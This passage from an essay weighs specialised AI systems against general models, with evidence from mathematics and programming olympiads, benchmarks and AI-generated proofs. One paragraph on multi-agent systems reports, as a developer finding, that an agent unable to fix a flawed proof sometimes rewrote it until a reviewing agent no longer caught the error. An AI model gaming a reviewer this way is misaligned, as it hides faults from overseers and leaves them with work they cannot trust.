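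AlphaFold has contributed much less to general AI than it took from it. Baker's group reused its ideas, but for the same problem. Rothman says AlphaFold has not yet yielded general principles of how proteins fold, and he compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. The imbalance supports the case for working on general methods, since AlphaFold 2 would have looked very different without attention. But attention had already proved useful in translation, which is also a specific problem, so the history does not clearly favour either side.

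### Weather forecasts

Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell on a supercomputer. DeepMind's GraphCast learns from decades of past weather instead. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and then feeds its predictions back in until the forecast covers ten days. GenCast, a later system, produces a range of possible forecasts, which helps people judge how likely a storm is.

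DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physical model on most measures. Once trained, it also needs far less computing power for each forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside the physical one in its regular service since 2025.

The AI models still depend on physics, because the records they learn from are partly the output of physical models, which fill in the weather between observations. Weather is close to an ideal case for a specialised system because it has a long record, the gaps in that record can be filled, and forecasts can be checked a few days later.

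### Listening for nuclear tests

For the system that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, the general tool came first. The system runs in Vienna and receives signals from seismic detectors around the world. Russell told Ford that its model contains what researchers know about how signals travel through the earth, where the stations are, and how much noise they pick up, along with how uncertain each of these is. When the day's signals arrive, a general inference method identifies the events that probably caused them, their location, depth and size, and which might have been nuclear explosions.

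The principle is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event at a certain place and time. A station registers a real event 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If one station registers a signal, the probability of a real event is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%.

If a second station registers it independently, the probability rises to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. The actual system does this kind of calculation in real time, with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables.

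The system is useful evidence because it relies on knowledge of geophysics instead of a huge collection of labelled examples, which would be hard to get because secret nuclear tests are rare. It also suggests that investing in general tools can help with applications, though a programming language is very far from general-purpose AI. The system's performance is less certain. Russell said that it seemed to be working pretty well, but he presented it as an example of what can be done with the kind of language his own group develops.

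### Self-driving cars

Russell and Jordan both used cars to make their case, so we can compare their expectations with what happened. In 2018 Russell told Ford that some of the cars being tested in California still needed human intervention as often as once a mile. Waymo had a better record, but he thought it was several years away from handling a wide range of conditions. He said we would be lucky to have the problem sufficiently solved within five years, while Ford usually told people it would take 10 to 15.

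Five years later, Waymo was selling driverless rides in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, but nobody yet offered the trip Ford had asked about, between two random places in Manhattan. Russell's caution was therefore about right. Waymo had made the problem smaller by choosing where its cars would drive and mapping those areas in detail. This is a typical way for a specialised system to succeed before it can handle everything.

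Waymo's taxis also went into service on roads full of human drivers, without anything like the air traffic control that Jordan had in mind. A better artificial driver was evidently enough to provide a useful service. But Jordan's argument was about whether traffic as a whole would flow well, and a small fleet of taxis in a few cities cannot test that.

### An expert system for cancer

IBM's Watson is a well-known case of a specialised system applied to a problem too broad for it. In 2011 Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then adapted it to recommend cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent several years and tens of millions of dollars on one such project, then shelved it before doctors had adopted it for routine care.

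Quiz questions have short answers, many of which appear somewhere in writing. A doctor choosing a treatment has to make sense of untidy notes, weigh conflicting studies and consider the patient's other illnesses and wishes. Watson's skill at retrieving answers covered only part of this. The project also had ordinary management problems, and the hospital changed its patient records system partway through, so lack of breadth was probably not the only cause.

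A failure like this does not show that medicine must wait for general AI. Russell told Ford that he expected more from models that contain knowledge of how the body works. Researchers worked hard on such models in the 1960s and 1970s, but those models described a single, completely predictable person who does not exist. Newer probabilistic models can describe a whole population and the uncertainty about each patient. Russell wanted to combine them with observations to diagnose patients and plan treatment. Such a system would be broader than Watson for Oncology but still built for medicine.

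### Which problems people choose

The solved problems are not a random sample of the problems people would like to solve. Le Cun and colleagues picked digits partly because they were simple. Hassabis chooses problems that meet his three conditions for present-day AI, as proteins, games and weather do. Even if specialised systems solved every problem he selected, that would be little evidence that they could solve the ones he passed over.

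People also did much of the work that made these problems suitable for specialised systems. Contractors separated the digits, bank staff dealt with the cheques the machine rejected, and biologists filled the Protein Data Bank and organised a fair contest. For many diseases nobody has done comparable work, and a laboratory may have to spend years collecting measurements before a system has anything to learn from.

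## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

The cheque reader and AlphaFold had no general models to compete with. By 2023, general models could attempt many of the tasks that specialised systems were built for, so researchers could give both the same tests. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) suggests that general models should eventually do better on such tests. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation work best in the end, by a large margin.

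### What the bitter lesson predicts

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the same sequence of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, and it gets better for a while. Then it stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Eventually somebody overtakes it with search or learning on a much larger scale. In the 1970s, for example, speech programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that contained much less knowledge and did much more calculation.

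Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as 100 times more computation would, and the computation a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. A program without that knowledge would then need roughly 120 months (18 × log₂(100)) to reach the expert program's present level. If developers also raised their budgets so that computation doubled every six months, it would need about 40 months.

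By then, however, the expert program could also be running on the new computers, and if it gained as much from them, it would keep its lead. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that built-in knowledge makes a program worse at using extra computation. His examples fit the claim, but he picked them to illustrate it. AlphaFold 2 is at least a partial exception, since it learned from a lot of data but also had substantial knowledge about molecules built in.

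Sutton's bitter lesson is about methods, not directly about how many tasks a system should handle. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for general methods because it relied on massive search, even though it could play only chess. Predicting how general models will perform requires a further premise, such as that developers use the most computation to train them because one training run serves many customers. In that case, a specialised system should lead at first, and a general model should later catch up without the specialised system's hand-built parts. Adding such parts to the later general model should also help less than adding them to an earlier one.

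### From formal proofs to plain language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems.

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a version of the company's general model, Gemini, first translated about a million maths problems into formal language. A second network, using the same algorithm as AlphaZero, searched for proofs or disproofs and learned from each one that passed the check. During the contest, it practised on variations of the problems until it could solve the originals. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language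 model with a separate program for geometric reasoning.

A year later, the company entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel and writes its proofs in ordinary language. It officially achieved gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
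|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal language | Official text |
| Graders | Two prominent mathematicians | IMO coordinators |

The scores alone are weak evidence that the general model was better, because the two systems took different exams and Gemini solved only one more problem. The specialised system finished a point below the gold threshold for human contestants, and Gemini finished exactly on it. The change in working conditions is more impressive, because Gemini needed no experts to translate the problems and finished in hours instead of days.

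The model was still partly specialised, but through its training data and instructions rather than its design. Google DeepMind had trained this version further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions, and added hints about IMO problems to its instructions. AlphaProof also had general elements, since it contained a pretrained language model and relied on search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends.

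An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI also scored 35, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), although former medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model's developers also wanted it to cope with ambiguity and nuance. They were using a specific contest to work towards generality, as the spillover claim would lead us to expect.

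AlphaProof's one remaining advantage was that Lean had checked its proofs, whereas somebody had to read Gemini's to find out if they were right. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's designers admit it has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, so this advantage did not automatically extend to the rest of mathematics.

### Perfect scores

By July 2026 the olympiad had become too easy to distinguish between the best systems. Only seven of 666 human contestants got full marks. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that two AI systems, Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0, also got full marks under official grading. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes the RedNote system as the lightest in a family of three models. These results can't show what general training alone achieves, because a perfect score doesn't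 measure how much olympiad training a model has had.

An investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics company Axiom Math. These results deserve less weight because he organised the test himself and agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers.

A more specialised entry did worse. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started with Nvidia's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two copies of it to write and check proofs. For each problem, the general model and the two specialists wrote 384 attempts. The specialists then judged every attempt 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got a perfect score all 16 times. Otherwise it revised the most promising attempts and tried again.

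The system scored 30 under official grading, one point above the gold threshold. It solved four problems and got one point on each of the other two. The run produced about 2.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). After the deadline, the system used another 890 GPU-hours to produce a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians thought was worth four points. Specialised training and extensive search were evidently not enough to match the best systems of that year.

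When different companies' systems score differently, the cause could be the model, its training or the software around it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) isolates the software's effect by running the same models on the 2026 problems with both their developers' own coding agents and a system called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points with its developer's agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points from AutoFyn. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with both.

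This looks like Sutton's pattern, in which additions help a strong model less. But part of the decline is unavoidable, because a model that already has full marks cannot gain more. AutoFyn also could not make up for everything a model lacked. In 18 runs across the two set-ups, the models below the top level never solved Problem 3. AI models again did the first round of grading, and three former medallists reviewed their reports.

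### FrontierMath's hardest tier

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, left more room for comparison. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, describes how thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems that might occupy a professional or a very gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be one exact number, typically at least 20 digits long, so nobody had to check a proof.

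Epoch AI gave the test to Google's AI co-mathematician a year later, entering the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. The system is a team of software agents, many of which run on the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents try several approaches at once, search the literature, write code and criticise one another's drafts. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 23 correct answers out of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Epoch AI's usual set-up.

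Some of the 29-point gain may come from more computation rather than from the design of the team. Epoch AI normally limits how much text a model can produce, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and had up to 48 hours for each problem. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and failed to solve two that others had solved.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By then Epoch AI had revised the benchmark, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. If the same share of the old Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the co-mathematician had lost a point on every one, its corrected score would have been about 90%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the gap between the co-mathematician's 48% and Astra's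 97.6% can't be attributed entirely to progress.

The evidence that general models improved quickly is better. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that the best models scored about 10% on the benchmark in October 2025 and that Claude Fable reached 90% by the following summer. OpenAI helped pay for the benchmark, so it is reassuring that Anthropic's models scored nearly as well as OpenAI's. A laboratory that had spent a year designing a team of agents around an older model might therefore have lost its advantage within months.

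### Programming contests

OpenAI ran one of the clearest comparisons on its own models. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) consists of six programming problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn part of the points by solving easier versions, called subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and added a procedure designed by people. The result, o1-ioi, worked like this:

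1. It wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask.
2. It also wrote test inputs, ran the programs on them, and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups by their test results and by a learned estimate of quality.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model o3 had no such procedure. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives both models' ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

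| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Extra training added 134 rating points, and the hand-designed selection added 407. The newer model scored another 510 points higher without either. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor with a 510-point lead would be expected to finish ahead about 95% of the time.

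At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, while 50 randomly chosen programs would have earned 156. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360, although it wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem and OpenAI used a much simpler rule to choose among them. It had also learned to check its work when an answer was hard to verify, often by writing a slow program that tried every possibility and comparing the results with those of its fast program.

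Sutton would predict this result, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation. OpenAI had given o3, the newer general model, much more reinforcement learning than the older specialised one. Nobody reported how o3 would have done if it had also been tuned for contests.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) come closer to filling that gap in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They trained two Nemotron models on programming solutions written by other general models. The table shows the share of the maximum IOI 2025 score each model earned with one attempt per problem.

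| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | General model that wrote the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7% | 48.5% | 55.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Ultra | 45.5% | 50.7% | 55.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Ultra | 45.5% | 59.4% | 66.0% (GLM 5.2) |

Tuning helped every time, but no tuned model matched the general model it had learned from. A laboratory that could use GLM 5.2 directly would have had no reason to train Ultra, at least for single attempts. The weaker model gained far more than the stronger one, which fits Sutton's pattern, but the weaker model also received more training.

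Cost is a better argument for specialising. The tuned Nano did slightly better than the untuned Ultra, and it uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with Ultra's 55 billion. Someone who needs millions of programs might well prefer the tuned Nano.

Repeated attempts made a larger difference than tuning. In Ficek and colleagues' procedure, a model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten, and uses their scores to write the next batch. After five rounds, Ultra's IOI 2025 score rose to 502 points, from 304 for a single attempt. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already used a hand-designed selection procedure to bring the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold level on the same problems.

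At IOI 2026, a version of Ultra adapted for the contest scored 535.4 in an unofficial run during the event, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system kept to the human time and submission limits but used up to 760 graphics processors, so the conditions were not equal. The standard five-round procedure later averaged 521.72 over five runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adapted version's higher score may be due to chance.

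o3 did not need o1-ioi's elaborate procedure, but other procedures still added nearly 200 points a year and a half later. Sutton could answer that trying many programs and learning from the results is search, and so a general method. That is fair, but the bitter lesson becomes hard to refute if every successful addition counts as search or learning.

### Medicine and finance

Medicine provided an early test of whether specialised training was necessary. In 2023 Google adapted a general model to medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got a higher score from GPT-4 on questions like those in the American medical licensing exam, without training it further. Their method, Medprompt, showed the model similar questions with worked answers, asked it to reason step by step, and chose the most common answer from several attempts. In finance, Bloomberg trained a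 model partly on its own archive of financial documents, but GPT-4 soon did better on several of the same tests.

Both results are old and come from exam-style questions, which a model may have seen in training. A model that has memorised 20% of an exam and can answer 80% of the remaining questions would score 84%, higher than a model that scored 82% without having memorised any. The olympiads largely avoid this problem by setting new questions each year. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas a doctor seeing a real patient has to work out which facts are relevant.

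In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) took such medical systems as a model for the whole field. They proposed aiming for a "specialized generalist", which beats 90% of skilled adults in at least one field and is about as good as an unskilled person at most other things. They argued that this would lead to valuable uses sooner than trying to improve every ability at once, and that the data from those uses would then help make AI more general.

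A laboratory could compromise between solving general AI first and applying AI first by taking a general model, making it excellent at one disease, and broadening it later. But the tuning could damage the model's general abilities, as supervised fine-tuning on maths did in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also thought that general models were gaining expertise in particular skills extremely slowly. Within two years, they were winning gold medals in mathematics and programming, so the case for pursuing expertise separately in those fields is weaker than it was in 2024.

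### Weather grids, patient tables and robots

The olympiads and exams suit language models because people can write the questions and answers as text. Much scientific data has a different form, and the case for specialised systems is stronger there.

A weather map with a grid point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. If each point has five measurements and each measurement takes three tokens, one map takes about 15.6 million tokens. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps needs 40 maps, or roughly 620 million tokens. That is nearly as many as Moshkov and colleagues' system generated to find all six of its olympiad submissions. A specialised weather model takes in the numbers directly and doesn't have to write them out. Protein structures raise the same difficulty, because the answer is a position in space for every atom.

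For tables of patient records, the choice between a general and a specialised model depends on how many records there are. A general model may already have learned that a certain blood value suggests liver damage. If this knowledge is worth as much as data on 50 patients, it supplies about 71% of the total information in a study of 20 patients, but only 1% in a study of 5,000. In the larger study, a small program trained on the hospital's own table can learn nearly everything it needs. A general model is therefore more useful for studying a rare disease than a common one such as diabetes.

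Robots add the problem of speed. A mechanical hand that corrects its grip 100 times a second has ten milliseconds for each command. If a general model takes a second to respond, it is too slow to stop a slipping glass from falling. A good score on a simulated benchmark such as RoboDojo doesn't show that a model is fast enough for a real robot, because a simulation can be paused until the model responds. A general model could still choose what the robot should pick up and leave the grip to a fast specialised controller.

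A laboratory also needs to know when to trust a prediction. If its chemists can test only ten of 1,000 suggested molecules, a system that gives reliable probabilities may be more useful than one that is right slightly more often but assigns every prediction the same confidence. AlphaFold's reliability estimates help researchers judge which of its predictions to trust.

General models can also judge their own work, but the judges may share the same weaknesses. In the olympiad run by Moshkov and colleagues, the system's own judges estimated its total at about 32 points, and a separate group of AI judges gave nearly the same estimate. The official score was 30. Both groups had given too much credit on the two problems the system failed to solve. Adding more judges of the same kind would probably not have exposed the mistake.

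These reasons to expect specialised systems to do well may not last. A developer could train a general model directly on weather maps or protein structures, which would give it the right data, though not necessarily the speed or the low cost.

### General models that use specialised tools

A general model can operate a specialised system instead of replacing it. Google's AI co-mathematician did this with a question about geometric tilings. It turned the main part of the question into a satisfiability problem, where the task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Specialised programs called SAT solvers are very good at such problems.

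A tiny example shows the method. Can dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, exactly cover a T-shape made of squares A, B and C in a row and square D below B? There are three places for a domino: AB, BC and BD. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be true if there is a domino in each of these places. The conditions include the following:

- *p* must be true, because only AB covers A.
- *q* must be true, because only BC covers C.
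- *p* and *q* cannot both be true, because the dominoes would overlap at B.

No combination satisfies all three, so the tiling is impossible. A solver can run the same check on far more squares and conditions than anyone could by hand.

The solver can't read the original question or recognise that it is about satisfiability. The general model did both, and in the real case this took several non-trivial adaptations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think, working without the co-mathematician's set-up, both tried to answer by pure theory, which was much harder. The combination can also fail if the general model leaves out a condition, because the solver will then correctly solve a different problem from the one asked.

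General models can also write the tools they need. Before the last round at IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues' system wrote 50 programs to generate test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. It kept 100 inputs, ran all its candidate solutions on them, wrote another program to rank the results, and submitted the top ten. These tools were useful for only one problem, so nobody would have paid a programmer to write them.

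Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same idea to improve a program over many rounds. Suppose somebody wants to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The steps are roughly these:

1. A person supplies a simple program that places the circles, and a second program that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.
2. A general model reads some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
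3. The computer runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go back into the collection, and the process repeats.

The final product is a specialised program that can run without the general model, so the expensive model only has to be used once. This reduces specialised systems' advantage in speed and cost per prediction. But the method works only if a program can score each attempt. A program can easily measure circles, but none can yet determine within seconds whether a drug will cure patients.

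Without an independent check, a group of general models may accept a faulty argument. The co-mathematician's developers found that an agent unable to repair such an argument would sometimes rewrite it until the reviewing agent no longer noticed the fault. They say this false agreement was relatively rare, but it is also hard for people to spot. In other cases, the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each revision.

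The mixed approach makes it less risky for the laboratory to start with a specialised system. A program that predicts liver damage is still useful when a better general model appears, because the new model can call it, test it or help improve it. Starting early saves time only if the early work remains usable when the tools change, which is most likely for a well-tested predictor with a clear input and output.

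## Results when general models are put to work

The olympiad and benchmark problems in those comparisons all had known answers, whereas a laboratory looking for a cure needs an answer that nobody has. Open problems in mathematics are a closer match, and they have the advantage that a computer can check a formal proof. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A pre-release version of the same model scored 3% on a set of open problems.

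### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has catalogued 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Some of Erdős's problems became central to whole fields, while others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the open problems he considered both important and difficult, and his choices became a benchmark of 68 conjectures (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

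*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) aims to correct several faults that the mathematician Terence Tao had found in the evidence about AI and mathematics. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and part of an announced solution may already be in the literature. That last fault embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when one of its managers claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing research that Bloom had missed.

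Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. Astra solved two conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

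Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. The table covers all of Astra's attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Most of the other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

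The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,400 in total, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. Knowing in advance which problems the model could solve would reduce the cost to a few hundred dollars per answer.

The failures do not prove that the other problems are out of reach. If Astra could solve a problem one time in ten, it would have a 73% chance of failing three times in a row. Requiring a Lean proof also makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because somebody first had to formalise a deep result that the proof relied on.

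Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The figure eight weeks earlier was 3%, but that counted only solutions by one model on a fixed budget, whereas the 25% includes solutions by anyone at any cost.

Mathematicians had cared about these problems for decades, so the solutions are further evidence against the claim that general AI must be solved before AI is applied to other problems, unless Astra is already AGI, as Greg Brockman believes.

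### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. If the estimate leaves out failed attempts, the figure to compare it with is the few hundred dollars Epoch AI spent on Astra's successes, not the $44,000.

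The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people did little to guide the search.

This time OpenAI also gave some idea of how often the attempts failed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This figure is rough because OpenAI published the results it judged significant and may have left out correct but minor ones. It also did not publish the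 prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Mathematicians soon found mistakes. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but few people had read the rest by then.

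About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, though he thinks some contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Publishing them would be especially useful to laboratories, which need to know where such a model is likely to fail.

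The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

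### Who reads the proofs

The model can produce proofs much faster than people can understand them. In September, Astra found the first proof of a conjecture that interested Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it, according to *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026). Four hours after seeing that OpenAI had also published a proof, Kogler posted his own paper, which he says is much better.

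If each of the 372 problems took two people ten days, reading the release would take 7,440 person-days, or about 34 years for one mathematician working 220 days a year. The total could be much lower if many proofs are short, or higher if others are like the bin-worthy paper. Either way, expert attention is now the scarce resource, and a faster model would increase the number of proofs waiting to be read.

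Lean reduces this work, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because a Lean proof guarantees only that the statement follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the Lean and written proofs in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

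A committee of five physicists spent about two weeks checking another of OpenAI's claims, that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the version approved by the Lean proof checker, around a million lines of code, matched the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, written after the committee released the full proof, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls the claim to have solved half of the official problem untrue and sees few of the new ideas that he thinks a real solution will need.

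A laboratory may benefit from a proof it doesn't understand. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared him some technical difficulties, though he doesn't know whether anyone understands it and nobody has finished checking it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his remarks from the Financial Times. It also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and that researchers have since verified it. These reports are secondhand, so they deserve some caution.

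### From a theorem to a useful tool

Even a correct proof may change little outside mathematics. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the new proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments well.

Some of the latest results look more practical. On 24 November OpenAI published a method it claims is faster than the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used in devices such as mobile phones and medical scanners. For *n* measurements, the standard method takes about *n*·log *n* steps and the new one about *n*·√(log *n*), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

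For a million measurements, log₂ *n* is about 20, and its square root is about 4.5. If the steps took equally long, the new method would be about 4.5 times faster. But if each new step took five times as long as an old one, the new method would be slower for any signal with fewer than about 33 million measurements. Engineers have to write the program and test it on real hardware to find out which method is faster. The same release included a claimed faster way to multiply matrices, which would matter for training AI, but its practical value is just as uncertain.

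Root.cz also reports that many of these results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. If mathematicians confirm this, the model has built a tool that works on several problems, and a lucky search is less likely to explain that than a single solution. The main claims have Lean proofs, but human review had only begun.

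### What models may lack

The case for relying on general models is weaker in the natural sciences, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the models lack abilities that a scientist needs. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that current AI systems, though useful collaborators, cannot run a whole research project in a natural science. They exempt mathematics, because a proof checker can find an error within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and give an ambiguous result.

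Their main example is the search for a solid material that carries lithium ions through a battery. A program can generate thousands of candidates that should conduct well. But a good battery material must also stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and a factory must be able to make it in bulk. In current projects, a scientist has to decide which of these requirements is holding the field back. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI pushes people towards whatever is easiest to measure.

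Hao and others studied 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63% as AI spread. The higher publication and citation counts may partly reflect who adopts AI, since productive scientists in fields with plenty of data have more reason to use it. The narrowing is small, but it is what one would expect if scientists move towards problems that suit AI.

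The October manuscripts are mixed evidence on how well the model chooses problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven relevant. One expert's taste is weak evidence, but it suggests that if the model did choose some of the problems, it did not always choose ones that specialists cared about.

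Bisht and colleagues also argue that models lack knowledge that scientists never write down. An experienced chemist knows which published recipes fail in practice and which measurements look too clean. Failed experiments rarely reach a journal, so a model trained on journals learns little about them. In 2016 Raccuglia and others trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, and its suggestions worked better than those of experienced chemists. That program was specialised, but a general model could also learn from such records if laboratories kept and shared them. Some of the apparent lack of ability in general models is therefore due to missing data.

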